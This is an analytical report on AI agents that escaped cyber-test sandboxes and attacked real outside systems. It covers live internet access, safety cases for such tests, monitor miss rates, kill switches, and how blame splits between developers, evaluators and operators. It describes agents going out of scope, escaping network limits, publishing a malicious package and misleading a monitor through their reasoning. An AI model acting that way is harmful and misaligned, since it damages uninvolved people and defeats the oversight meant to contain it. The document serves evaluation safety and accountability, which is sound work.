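Reviewing transcripts after a run can identify victims who don't know they were affected, though it can't protect anyone from that run. According to the SC Media commentary, two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until the company told them. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

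A review also has to cover the right runs, and Anthropic's first search missed a set of them. The SC Media commentary proposes that every test leave a "receipt" recording which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. An operator who discovers a bad setting months later could then identify every run that used it. The US agencies also ask operators to preserve the model and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. This conflicts a little with deleting infrastructure after each run, but operators can save a copy first.

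### The dispute over live internet access

Security firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malware under study could not damage other people's computers. Some specialists now want to loosen that isolation for AI tests. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, defended controlled access, telling Bloomberg that evaluators have to get as close as possible to the threat scenario they are testing. Irregular is not a neutral party, because it sells such tests and its own error caused several of the intrusions. But other specialists also worry that a sealed environment hides what a model can do.

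OpenAI has moved away from live internet access, which it says is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", a wording that leaves room for exceptions. Its models instead use a large store of saved and indexed pages. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has also disabled live web access in its internal evaluations.

A stored copy of the web addresses much of AISI's original case for internet access, because an agent can read documentation and download tools from it. The agent can't use it to register an account, send an email or publish a package. Leaving out those actions makes the test somewhat less realistic, because many real attacks involve them, but they are also how the 2026 agents reached outsiders.

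Designers can simulate the missing services, as AISI did in the 100 hacking challenges it built after its incident. The simulations reproduced the behaviour that had caused the trouble without involving a real programmer. However, a capable model may notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did, and a model that suspects one may behave differently.

This is the best argument for live access, but it applies more to propensity than to capability. If the tester has ordered a model to break into a network, the model's success depends mainly on its skill, and suspecting that the network is fake may not matter much. That suspicion matters far more when the tester wants to know whether the model would attack a stranger unasked. But running that test on the live internet means letting the model attack a stranger if it is inclined to. An operator can't use realism to justify a test that is realistic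 because it puts uninvolved people at risk.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a compromise from Ava Callegari, who wrote about the problem for WebProNews. She would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Tests would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions. The proposal fits the evidence well because evaluators would have to show that the earlier stages could not answer their question before exposing anyone else. An evaluator who needs an outside service could also ask its owner to take part, as a penetration tester would.

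Complete isolation also has drawbacks and can interfere with other controls. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on air-gapping, or physically separating a data centre from the internet. He says research teams would have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI calls complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need an outside connection.

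These objections carry less weight for a single cyber test than for a company's whole training operation. An outside evaluator usually needs a network connection to query the model, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers. But the software that manages the test can handle that connection, while the machine where the agent runs commands has no access to outside networks.

### What the Zero Energy range adds

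In December 2026, AISI published results that help show how much an evaluator can learn without outside targets. Its new cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines run software that detects attacks. The designers did not deliberately include a route that an attacker could follow through the network.

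The agents began on a machine with standard intrusion tools and no login details for the company's network. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research section. The developers' safeguards were off.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
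| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of problem-solving in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security does not say whether the agents had any outside connection, but everything they had to attack was inside the range. That weakens the claim that strong capability findings require live targets. The NCSC took the findings seriously enough to tell organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

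The range was still easier than many real networks. It had no human defenders, no real users and no cloud services for managing logins, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Live internet access would not have fixed most of these shortcomings. AISI could add defenders and simulated staff to a closed range. Only the cloud services would need an outside connection, and the provider could agree to that beforehand.

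Zero Energy also shows that a carefully built range can give models more access than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the simulated network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The test was therefore a weaker measure than AISI had planned of whether the models could get through the company's outer defences.

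As in Irregular's tests, the network allowed more access than the people running the test believed. Here the extra access led only to more of AISI's own simulated machines, so it damaged only the measurement. To catch this kind of fault, operators have to test every route from the agent's machine, including those that lead further into the range.

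## What would a safety case for the test itself have to show?

A list of controls does not establish that a test is safe. AISI built its Zero Energy range with a specialist security firm, but a misconfigured router still gave the agents a route that nobody had planned. Other industries address this problem by requiring whoever runs a dangerous system to write a safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to operate.

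### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The main claim is what has to be true, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly in certain conditions. It is usually too broad to test directly, so the writer divides it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence such as test results or inspection records. The writer then argues that the narrower claims together establish the main one. A reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

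Safety cases are used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Britain has extended them to residential buildings taller than 18 metres or seven storeys. Harbottle writes in *Building safety and risk* that no system is free of risk. The owner therefore has to persuade itself and the regulator that it has taken all reasonable steps and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that before arguing that a system is safe, the designer draws a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, then states the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with the risks outside it. A safety case for Irregular's tests that covered only the prompt or only the network would have missed the conflict between the two.

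### Why AI safety cases left out the test

Writers on AI adopted safety cases mainly for decisions about release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Some earlier definitions were broader. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it, and Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases aimed, ideally, to limit the probability of catastrophe from either training or deployment. Anthropic noted that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

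Safety cases first used capability tests as evidence. In a 2024 template for a "cyber inability" case, the developer uses a model's poor results on hacking tests to argue that it cannot give hackers dangerous help. The template did not cover whether the tests themselves were dangerous. That was reasonable for weak models, because a model too weak to help an attacker after release was probably also too weak to hurt anyone during the test. Once a model does well on the tests, the developer can no longer argue inability, and the tests become dangerous to run.

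Company rules had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability was deployed, and added further requirements only at the top level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally and to some internal use where a model might get around oversight. Neither document clearly covers a pre-release hacking test.

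### OpenAI's September proposal

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training got past the company's network restrictions. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star".

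The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover technical safeguards and the people who approve a run. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, have models attack the sandbox to find its weaknesses, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block progress.

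IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes an approval process in which several senior managers review the safety case and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders of the run are responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI suggests including this responsibility in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

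OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practices, and it doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. As worded, the requirement would not necessarily have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because that test was an evaluation, not a training run.

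*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended the requirement for an approved safety case to every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these cases, so outsiders can't tell what it requires before it approves one. No other developer or evaluator appears to have published a safety case for a particular capability test. The Frontier Model Forum reports only that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring similar documentation for their safeguards.

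In a later proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. This could come too late for a hacking test, since the developer may learn from the test itself that the model has passed the limit. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which a developer can calculate without letting the model act. But OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and any that involve hacking would need their own safety case beforehand.

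### A short example

This example safety case is for a range like AISI's, where agents attack a simulated network and download tools through a filtered connection. Its main claim is that the test harms no person or organisation outside it. The claim applies only to a named version of the model, with specified safeguards removed, for a fixed number of runs on one version of the range. The safety case has to cover the agents' machines, any servers they share, the monitor and the staff on call.

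An outsider comes to harm only if an agent does something out of scope, the network lets it through, and nobody stops it in time. The four sub-claims below address these steps.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Network limits:** agents can download from listed addresses but can't reach or change anything else outside | Failed attempts to connect from the agent's own machine, repeated after every change; a record of strong models trying to get out | One successful outside connection; a shared server that nobody tested; a model stronger than those that tried to get out |
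| **Scope:** agents can finish or abandon the task without leaving the range | A person or script completing the task under the same instructions; a trial of the command for giving up | A forbidden first step; a target that disappears during the run; a command for giving up that fails |
| **Monitoring:** the monitor flags an out-of-scope action before it affects anyone | Results on planted attacks that the monitor's builders had not seen | More misses than the case allows; a monitor that accepts the agent's claim that a real target is simulated |
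| **Response:** staff or software stop the run before harm occurs | Timed drills, including at night and with key staff absent | An alert that nobody acts on; an automatic stop that fails; harm that happens faster than the stop |

None of the sub-claims depends on the model behaving well. Evidence of good behaviour can strengthen a case, but the operator should still be able to defend the test if the model behaves badly.

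OpenAI's experience shows why monitoring and response need separate evidence. The company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence for a claim about monitoring, although OpenAI already knew about the attack.

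The September escape then tested the monitors on something new. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. This incident would have contradicted the safety case's claim about response, but not its claim about monitoring.

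OpenAI has since introduced a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests for output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system triggers the stop, and programs the agent has already started may keep running.

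Deciding to shut down a test can take much longer than the shutdown itself. OpenAI's August target allowed 30 minutes for an alert. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave staff another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. With those times, a claim that staff could respond in time would fail for an attack as quick as Mythos 5's malicious package, unless the network blocked the upload.

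### How much evidence is enough

The main claim is that no outsider will come to harm, but test results can only support a low probability of harm. The operator has to decide how low that probability must be before seeing the results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI seems to assume its training has to go ahead and then tries to limit the incidents. Heelan thinks a company should first be able to guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems, but thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were limited and the company paid for it.

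The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any planned test. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 20.9%. Suppose that the network limits have failed and that a monitor misses 5% of such runs. The share of all runs that slip through is then:

0.209 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0105, or about 1%.

If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 43 slips through is:

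1 − (1 − 0.0105)^43 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

A monitor that catches 95% of out-of-scope runs would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing at least one in a batch of 43. The starting rate of 9 in 43 is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%, which puts the chance of at least one miss between about 21% and 53%.

The operator could instead try to show directly that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs would be 0.999^*n*. This falls to 5% at 2,995 runs, so the operator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

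| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Chance of at least one failure in 43 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.4% |

Three thousand runs is about 25 times the size of AISI's July test, and a single failure would raise the number of runs required to about 4,700. The operator would also have to collect this evidence on a closed range with simulated outsiders, because running the dangerous test thousands of times would expose real outsiders to the risk being measured.

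Testing the monitor directly takes less work. If 20.9% of runs go out of scope, the monitor can miss no more than about 0.5% of them to keep missed cases below 1 in 1,000 runs. Catching about 630 planted attacks in a row would show this with 95% confidence. If the true out-of-scope rate is 35%, the number rises above 1,000. The test could still overstate the monitor's reliability, because planted attacks may be easier to recognise than those a capable agent invents.

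Effective network limits would reduce all of these risks, because an out-of-scope action would also have to get past them. The claim that the limits work is therefore the most important part of the safety case, and it relies less on guesses about what the model will do.

### Why the arithmetic can mislead

The 36% figure assumes that the runs are independent. AISI's runs were not, because agents reused each other's accounts. A wrong network setting can also expose every run at once.

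If this kind of dependence makes failures cluster while the average rate stays the same, more batches will have no failures, but a bad batch may have many. The chance of at least one failure therefore does not necessarily rise. Dependence also weakens the evidence from clean runs. Three thousand runs on one range, with one prompt and one network setting, may give the operator little more evidence than a much smaller number would.

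The monitor's mistakes may not be independent either. A 5% miss rate could mean that it misses attacks at random, or that it always misses one kind of attack that made up 5% of the trial. If the model favours that kind, nearly every out-of-scope run could get through. At a failure rate of 20.9%, at least one failure in 43 runs would be almost certain. In Anthropic's experiment with the Mythos 5 attack, the agent's reasoning misled the monitor, which is a reason to worry about this.

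Clean runs also count as evidence of safety only if they resemble the planned test. An operator could have cited Anthropic's 141,006 runs, in which intrusions were far rarer than 1 in 1,000, and still have failed to anticipate what a model does when it cannot reach its target.

Evidence from tests of one model may not apply to a new one. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so even thousands of clean runs with Sol would have supported a claim only about Sol. A stronger model may also get through a barrier that stopped a weaker one. The operator can keep relying on records about parts that have not changed, such as the list of permitted addresses, but has to repeat any test whose result depends on what the model can do.

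### Would a safety case make the test safer?

Safety cases can become mere paperwork. Harbottle recalls that safety in British defence aviation was "pretty much a paper-work exercise" when Sir Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, makes a related criticism of AI companies. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the debate must look beyond rules and laws to culture. thezvi adds that people determined to game a rule can always do so.

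Haddon-Cave recommended better safety cases and an independent regulator. For a hacking test, the most useful improvement would be to write down in advance what would defeat each claim. If an approved case had listed a takeover of the package server as a defeater, OpenAI would have needed a new case before it restarted its tests on 7 July. Staff could still have written a bad one, but they would have had to explain why the server was now safe to share.

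Long doubts that established safety engineering can simply carry over to advanced AI, because applying it soon raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave. This is a serious problem for a safety case that depends on a model's goals. A test on a closed range is easier to defend, since much of the evidence concerns ordinary networks and shutdown procedures. But the same problem arises if the model can find flaws in the barrier that the barrier's designers cannot.

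The objection that a company approves its own tests is harder to answer. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and all of them work for the company that wants the results. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

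On 16 November, OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That could provide an independent check on some of the monitoring evidence, but the first assessments focus on training and internal use, not capability tests.

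Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff it speaks to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for these assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

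The terms do give Apollo some protection. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something staff had told it. These terms help outsiders publish criticism but don't give them the power to refuse a test. OpenAI has not proposed that governments have this power either. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company says its proposed international standards are not meant as a licensing or model approval scheme.

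The remaining objection is that a safety case could delay testing. Developers need test results before they can choose safeguards, and evaluators may already have little time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported in 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. A long review could use up that time or tempt a developer to skip the test. Stronger controls are also expensive. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored model activity.

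Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should start with rough risk management practices and improve them as they learn, because mature ones could take decades. A first safety case could start the same way. For a test on a closed range, it might be a few pages plus the results of the network checks, and later tests could reuse the parts that had not changed. This approach is much less suitable for a test with live internet access, because the operator might learn of a mistake by harming a stranger. While such a test is under review, the operator can usually run a closed version to get some of the results sooner.

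### Who should write, review and sign it

The operator should write the case, because it controls the network and watches the runs. The test designer has to show the operator that the agents can complete the task within the stated scope, and the developer has to disclose what it knows about the model's tendency to leave that scope. When two firms share the work, one of them has to check the whole case for contradictions, such as telling the model it is offline when its machine is connected to the internet.

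The reviewer should not depend on the person who wants the results, and should have enough technical access to test the network without relying on the operator's description. A separate team within the organisation might be enough for a fully closed range. If the agents will have any outside connection, someone from another organisation should review the case and be able to reject it, because the people at risk have no say in the decision. The NCSC could do this for AISI, as long as the staff who helped design a range did not also approve it.

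A senior person at the operator should sign the safety case and have the authority to cancel the test. OpenAI's system of several vetoes makes a run easier to stop, but a named signatory is still useful because group approval can leave nobody clearly in charge. The test designer and the developer should sign for the information they supplied. The approval should lapse when the model, prompt, network or set of removed safeguards changes, and the reviewer should then decide which evidence the operator must collect again.

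## How should responsibility be divided between the lab, the test designer and the operator?

A signature on a safety case shows who approved a test. If the test harms someone anyway, the questions of who caused the harm, who is to blame and who should put it right can have different answers.

### Four meanings of responsibility

A person causes harm if the harm would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. In this sense, the Irregular engineers who named a fictional company helped to cause the attack on the real company with the same name, whether or not they did anything wrong.

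People are to blame for a harm only if they were at fault, meaning they knew or should have known about the risk and could reasonably have acted differently.

A role can also bring a duty that exists before anything goes wrong. Whoever runs a hacking test has a duty to know whether its machines are online, even if the model never tries to leave the test environment. When something does go wrong, people are often to blame because they neglected such a duty.

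Repair means telling the victims, helping them clean up and compensating them. Someone can owe repair without being to blame, for instance because they exposed a stranger to a risk for their own purposes. Repair can also start before anyone settles who was at fault. In its July report, Anthropic said it was already working with two of the affected organisations to fix the damage.

### The problem of many hands

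The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common answers. One assigns responsibility to the person at the top of the hierarchy, however little they had to do with the decision. The other assigns it to the group as a whole, which hides the differences between its members.

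Thompson asked whether each person's action or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for anyone who should have found out. By this standard, an operator can't escape blame for an open connection by saying it thought the machine was offline, because checking was part of its job.

The main reply is that organisations can be at fault in ways their members are not. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a company can be a responsible agent in its own right. He warned that if we blame only individuals, we may find that none of them deserves much blame for a serious harm.

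Anthropic's tests with Irregular may be an example. The prompt and the live connection each looked normal to the staff responsible for them. The more serious fault was that neither firm had a reliable procedure for comparing the two. But Thompson's questions still apply to the managers whose job was to create that procedure.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways neither of them could have predicted. Matthias concluded that holding them responsible for behaviour they could not control would be unfair. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for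 some of the harm the machines do.

Computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that technology alone does not create a responsibility gap. People decide what to build, when to use it and who will be responsible for it, and they can refuse to use a machine until they have settled those questions.

Johnson's reply works well for the 2026 incidents, because people at Anthropic and Irregular only had to check whether the machine was online, not predict that Mythos 5 would publish a malicious Python package. Matthias's argument is stronger for the deception in AISI's test, but it does not excuse AISI's decision to give a hacking agent an open connection with little supervision.

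### Four grounds for assigning responsibility

Four considerations help to decide how much responsibility each party has.

- **Control** is the power to make the choice that created the risk. AISI controlled its own network settings.
- **Knowledge** covers what a party knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. A developer usually knows more than an evaluator about how its model behaves.
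- **Benefit** is what a party stood to gain from the test.
- **Ability to prevent** is the power to stop the harm, including harm that would result from someone else's choice. Anthropic did not run Irregular's network, but it could have withheld its models until someone had tested the connection.

Control over the test, knowledge of its risks and the ability to prevent harm are reasons both to blame a party and to make it repair the damage. Benefiting from the test is mainly a reason for repair, since profiting from a test does not make a company careless. But it seems unfair for the people who wanted the test to keep its results while a stranger pays for the damage.

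The developers needed the results to decide on releases and safeguards. Irregular gained money and reputation from the work. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AISI tests models for the public good, which may be a reason for the public to pay for AISI's mistakes. But the student who spent his time arguing with an AI agent on GitHub shouldn't have to bear the loss just because the test was in the national interest.

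If two firms each had a duty to check a connection and neither did, both can be fully to blame. They still have to divide the financial cost between them.

### Who made which decision

The table compares AISI's test with Anthropic's tests at Irregular. The last column gives the most important ground for assigning responsibility for each decision. Benefit is not listed there because it comes from the test as a whole.

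| Decision | AISI's test | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguards | AISI switched off the classifiers, with the developers' permission | Anthropic ran its models without classifiers or misuse monitoring | Control |
| Opening the connection or failing to check it | AISI opened it on purpose | Irregular hosted the environment; neither firm knew it was online | Control for AISI; ability to prevent for both firms |
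| Writing the prompt | AISI | Anthropic | Knowledge of whether the prompt was accurate and complete |
| Choosing the target's name | A keyword in AISI's scenario matched a real project | Irregular, in the Opus 4.7 incident | Knowledge, since a search may reveal a match |
| Watching the run | AISI, through general security monitoring only | Neither firm watched closely enough to notice | Ability to prevent |
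| Stopping the run | AISI, within an hour of the alert | Either firm, by closing the environment or withdrawing the model | Ability to prevent |

AISI made nearly every decision in its own test, so it bears most of the responsibility for how the test ran. It knew that the connection was open and the classifiers were off because it had chosen both settings, and nobody had misled it.

The developers still share some responsibility, because AISI needed their permission to switch off their classifiers. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew about the models' internet access. Axios's unnamed source said the parties had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which suggests that their expectations differed. But AISI says internet access was standard in its cyber tests, so a developer that asked would presumably have found out. Developers ought to ask what safeguards will replace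 their classifiers before they let a tester switch them off.

The developers had less chance to help during the test itself. They could presumably have cut off access to their models, but only if they had known something was wrong. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after stopping the runs.

Responsibility in the Irregular cases is harder to divide because each firm controlled only part of what went wrong. Irregular and Anthropic also describe the model's instructions differently. Irregular stresses that nothing in them sent models to the real domain, while Anthropic says nothing in the prompt kept them away from it. Both accounts can be true, but Irregular's leaves out the prompt's false statement about internet access, which Anthropic and OpenAI both report.

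Irregular had the stronger duty to know the state of the network, because it built and hosted the environment. It was also the only party that could have prevented the same fault from affecting several clients. Anthropic had a duty to make sure what it told the model was true, and it ran the evaluations regularly enough to have many chances to check. It also had the clearest control over the removal of safeguards.

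Time pressure makes responsibility harder to divide. Irregular works to short deadlines, and it says its new protocols have to work within the "constraints of the testing process". Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators often have only days to examine a model, and that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that sets a very short deadline shares responsibility for the checks it leaves no time for. But an evaluator that accepts the deadline isn't fully excused, because it could have refused to start until it had tested the connection.

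OpenAI had no partner to share the blame for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but many people inside the company were involved. The useful questions are who advised letting the test continue in June, who approved its restart in July, and what each of them knew.

### What the parties said about their own part

Anthropic made the most generous statement of any of the companies. In its July report, it said that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This wording stops short of accepting sole responsibility, and Anthropic said in the same report that measures on both its own side and Irregular's could have prevented the incidents.

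A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's responsibility more narrowly. It said that Anthropic's internal security posture was "not a contributing factor" because the incidents took place in a third party's environment. Yet the same post describes a company-wide security effort that began in April, for which Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, and admits that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Choosing which environments to secure is part of a company's security work, so it is hard to accept that Anthropic's security posture played no part.

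Anthropic also responded differently when AISI was in charge. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*, Anthropic stressed that AISI's prompts placed no specific restrictions on internet use and that the test ran without the usual safeguards. Both points are correct, but they apply equally to Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic later confirmed that none of its prompts in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope. The statement also doesn't mention that AISI needed Anthropic's agreement to remove the classifiers.

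By September, Anthropic was accepting more responsibility for its models' behavior. It wrote that Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of protection fail, and that its models had fallen short of that standard.

OpenAI blamed nobody by name and attributed the AISI and Irregular incidents to a combination of testing configurations, controls and the growing abilities of recent models. It promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. In doing so, it effectively acknowledged that the developer has a say in such decisions, but it did not say whether it had used that influence before AISI's test.

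AISI conceded that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", which is an understatement given how many of the decisions were its own. It also wrote that the behaviour had surfaced in "a controlled evaluation" and was exactly what the institute exists to uncover. AISI controlled the machines, but not what the agents could do to outsiders. Critics such as Willison were right to focus on the missing network restrictions. AISI deserves credit for saying openly that it had failed to revisit its judgement about risk, a more specific admission than any of the companies made at the time.

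In a brief first public response, an Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the firm appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" and was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A week later, a spokesperson told Martin that the known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and involved no sophisticated cyber action. Martin pointed out that this fits poorly with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package.

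Irregular argued in its postmortem that the real website was so easy to attack that the incident revealed little about any particular model. Even if weak security explains why the attack succeeded, the testers owe the site's owner just as much, since the owner had no reason to expect an attack from a safety test. Irregular admitted missing the clash of names but said much less about the open connection, which was the more important failure. This supports Alan Woodward's complaint that outsiders cannot check its account.

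### Blameless review and accountability

Anthropic linked its promise about the fixes to a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, the people involved in a failure explain what they did and why, and the organisation does not punish them for honest mistakes. The reviewers look for faults in the system that would have let another person make the same mistake. Software companies and other industries use such reviews because staff who fear punishment hide information.

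This approach suits much of what went wrong in 2026. If Irregular dismissed the engineer who missed an obscure domain, the next engineer might still miss one, and would be less likely to report it. OpenAI also needs to know why its on-call staff advised against stopping the test in June, and those staff are more likely to give a full answer if they don't expect to lose their jobs.

Dividing responsibility carries the danger that nobody is held responsible. Blaming the process can protect the managers who designed it or ignored warnings about it. Thompson's objection to collective responsibility applies here, because a finding that everyone contributed may hide the fact that one person had the authority to say no.

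Blameless review and accountability can coexist if they deal with different things. The review can protect staff who make honest mistakes and report them, while the organisation must still make amends to the victims and show that it has fixed the fault. Senior staff should also explain decisions they made knowingly. AISI's open connection was a policy that someone had accepted and nobody had reconsidered in time, which is different from a technician choosing the wrong setting. Protection should not cover people who conceal facts or knowingly ignore a danger.

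A blameless review also has to produce the facts that justify shielding those involved from blame. Anthropic and AISI published enough for outsiders to identify many of the decisions that mattered. Irregular has not explained how its connection came to be open, so the public has learned little in return for not asking who was at fault.

Avoiding blame is harder between two companies than within one. A developer and its contractor may later disagree about who should pay, which gives each a reason to be careful about what it admits. They can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to share technical evidence and to decide who pays in a separate process. Irregular similarly proposes that, before any incident happens, companies set up a framework for sharing transcripts and other forensic evidence.

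### Does the developer stay responsible for what it delegates?

Clinical trials offer one model for dividing responsibility. ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, defines the sponsor as the organisation that starts a trial and arranges its funding. The sponsor, often a drug company, can pay another firm to do much of the work, but under the guideline it must oversee that work and remains ultimately responsible for it.

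Under this rule, the developer would be responsible for the hacking tests it commissions, even if an evaluator's mistake caused the harm. A developer could not avoid responsibility by hiring someone else to run a dangerous test. The rule would also help victims, who can more easily identify the company behind a model than a testing firm they have never heard of.

Developers are well placed to take on this responsibility because they can set conditions before handing over a model. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, evaluators should keep cyber tests offline by default and check the connection before each one. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, after instructing it to stop and report if it succeeds. The prompt should phrase limits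 as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a statement that the model has no access may turn out to be false.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models while it worked on new practices, and has since resumed the evaluations under those practices. It could have asked for most of them before January. That counts in favour of holding the developer responsible, because it already had the power to prevent the harm.

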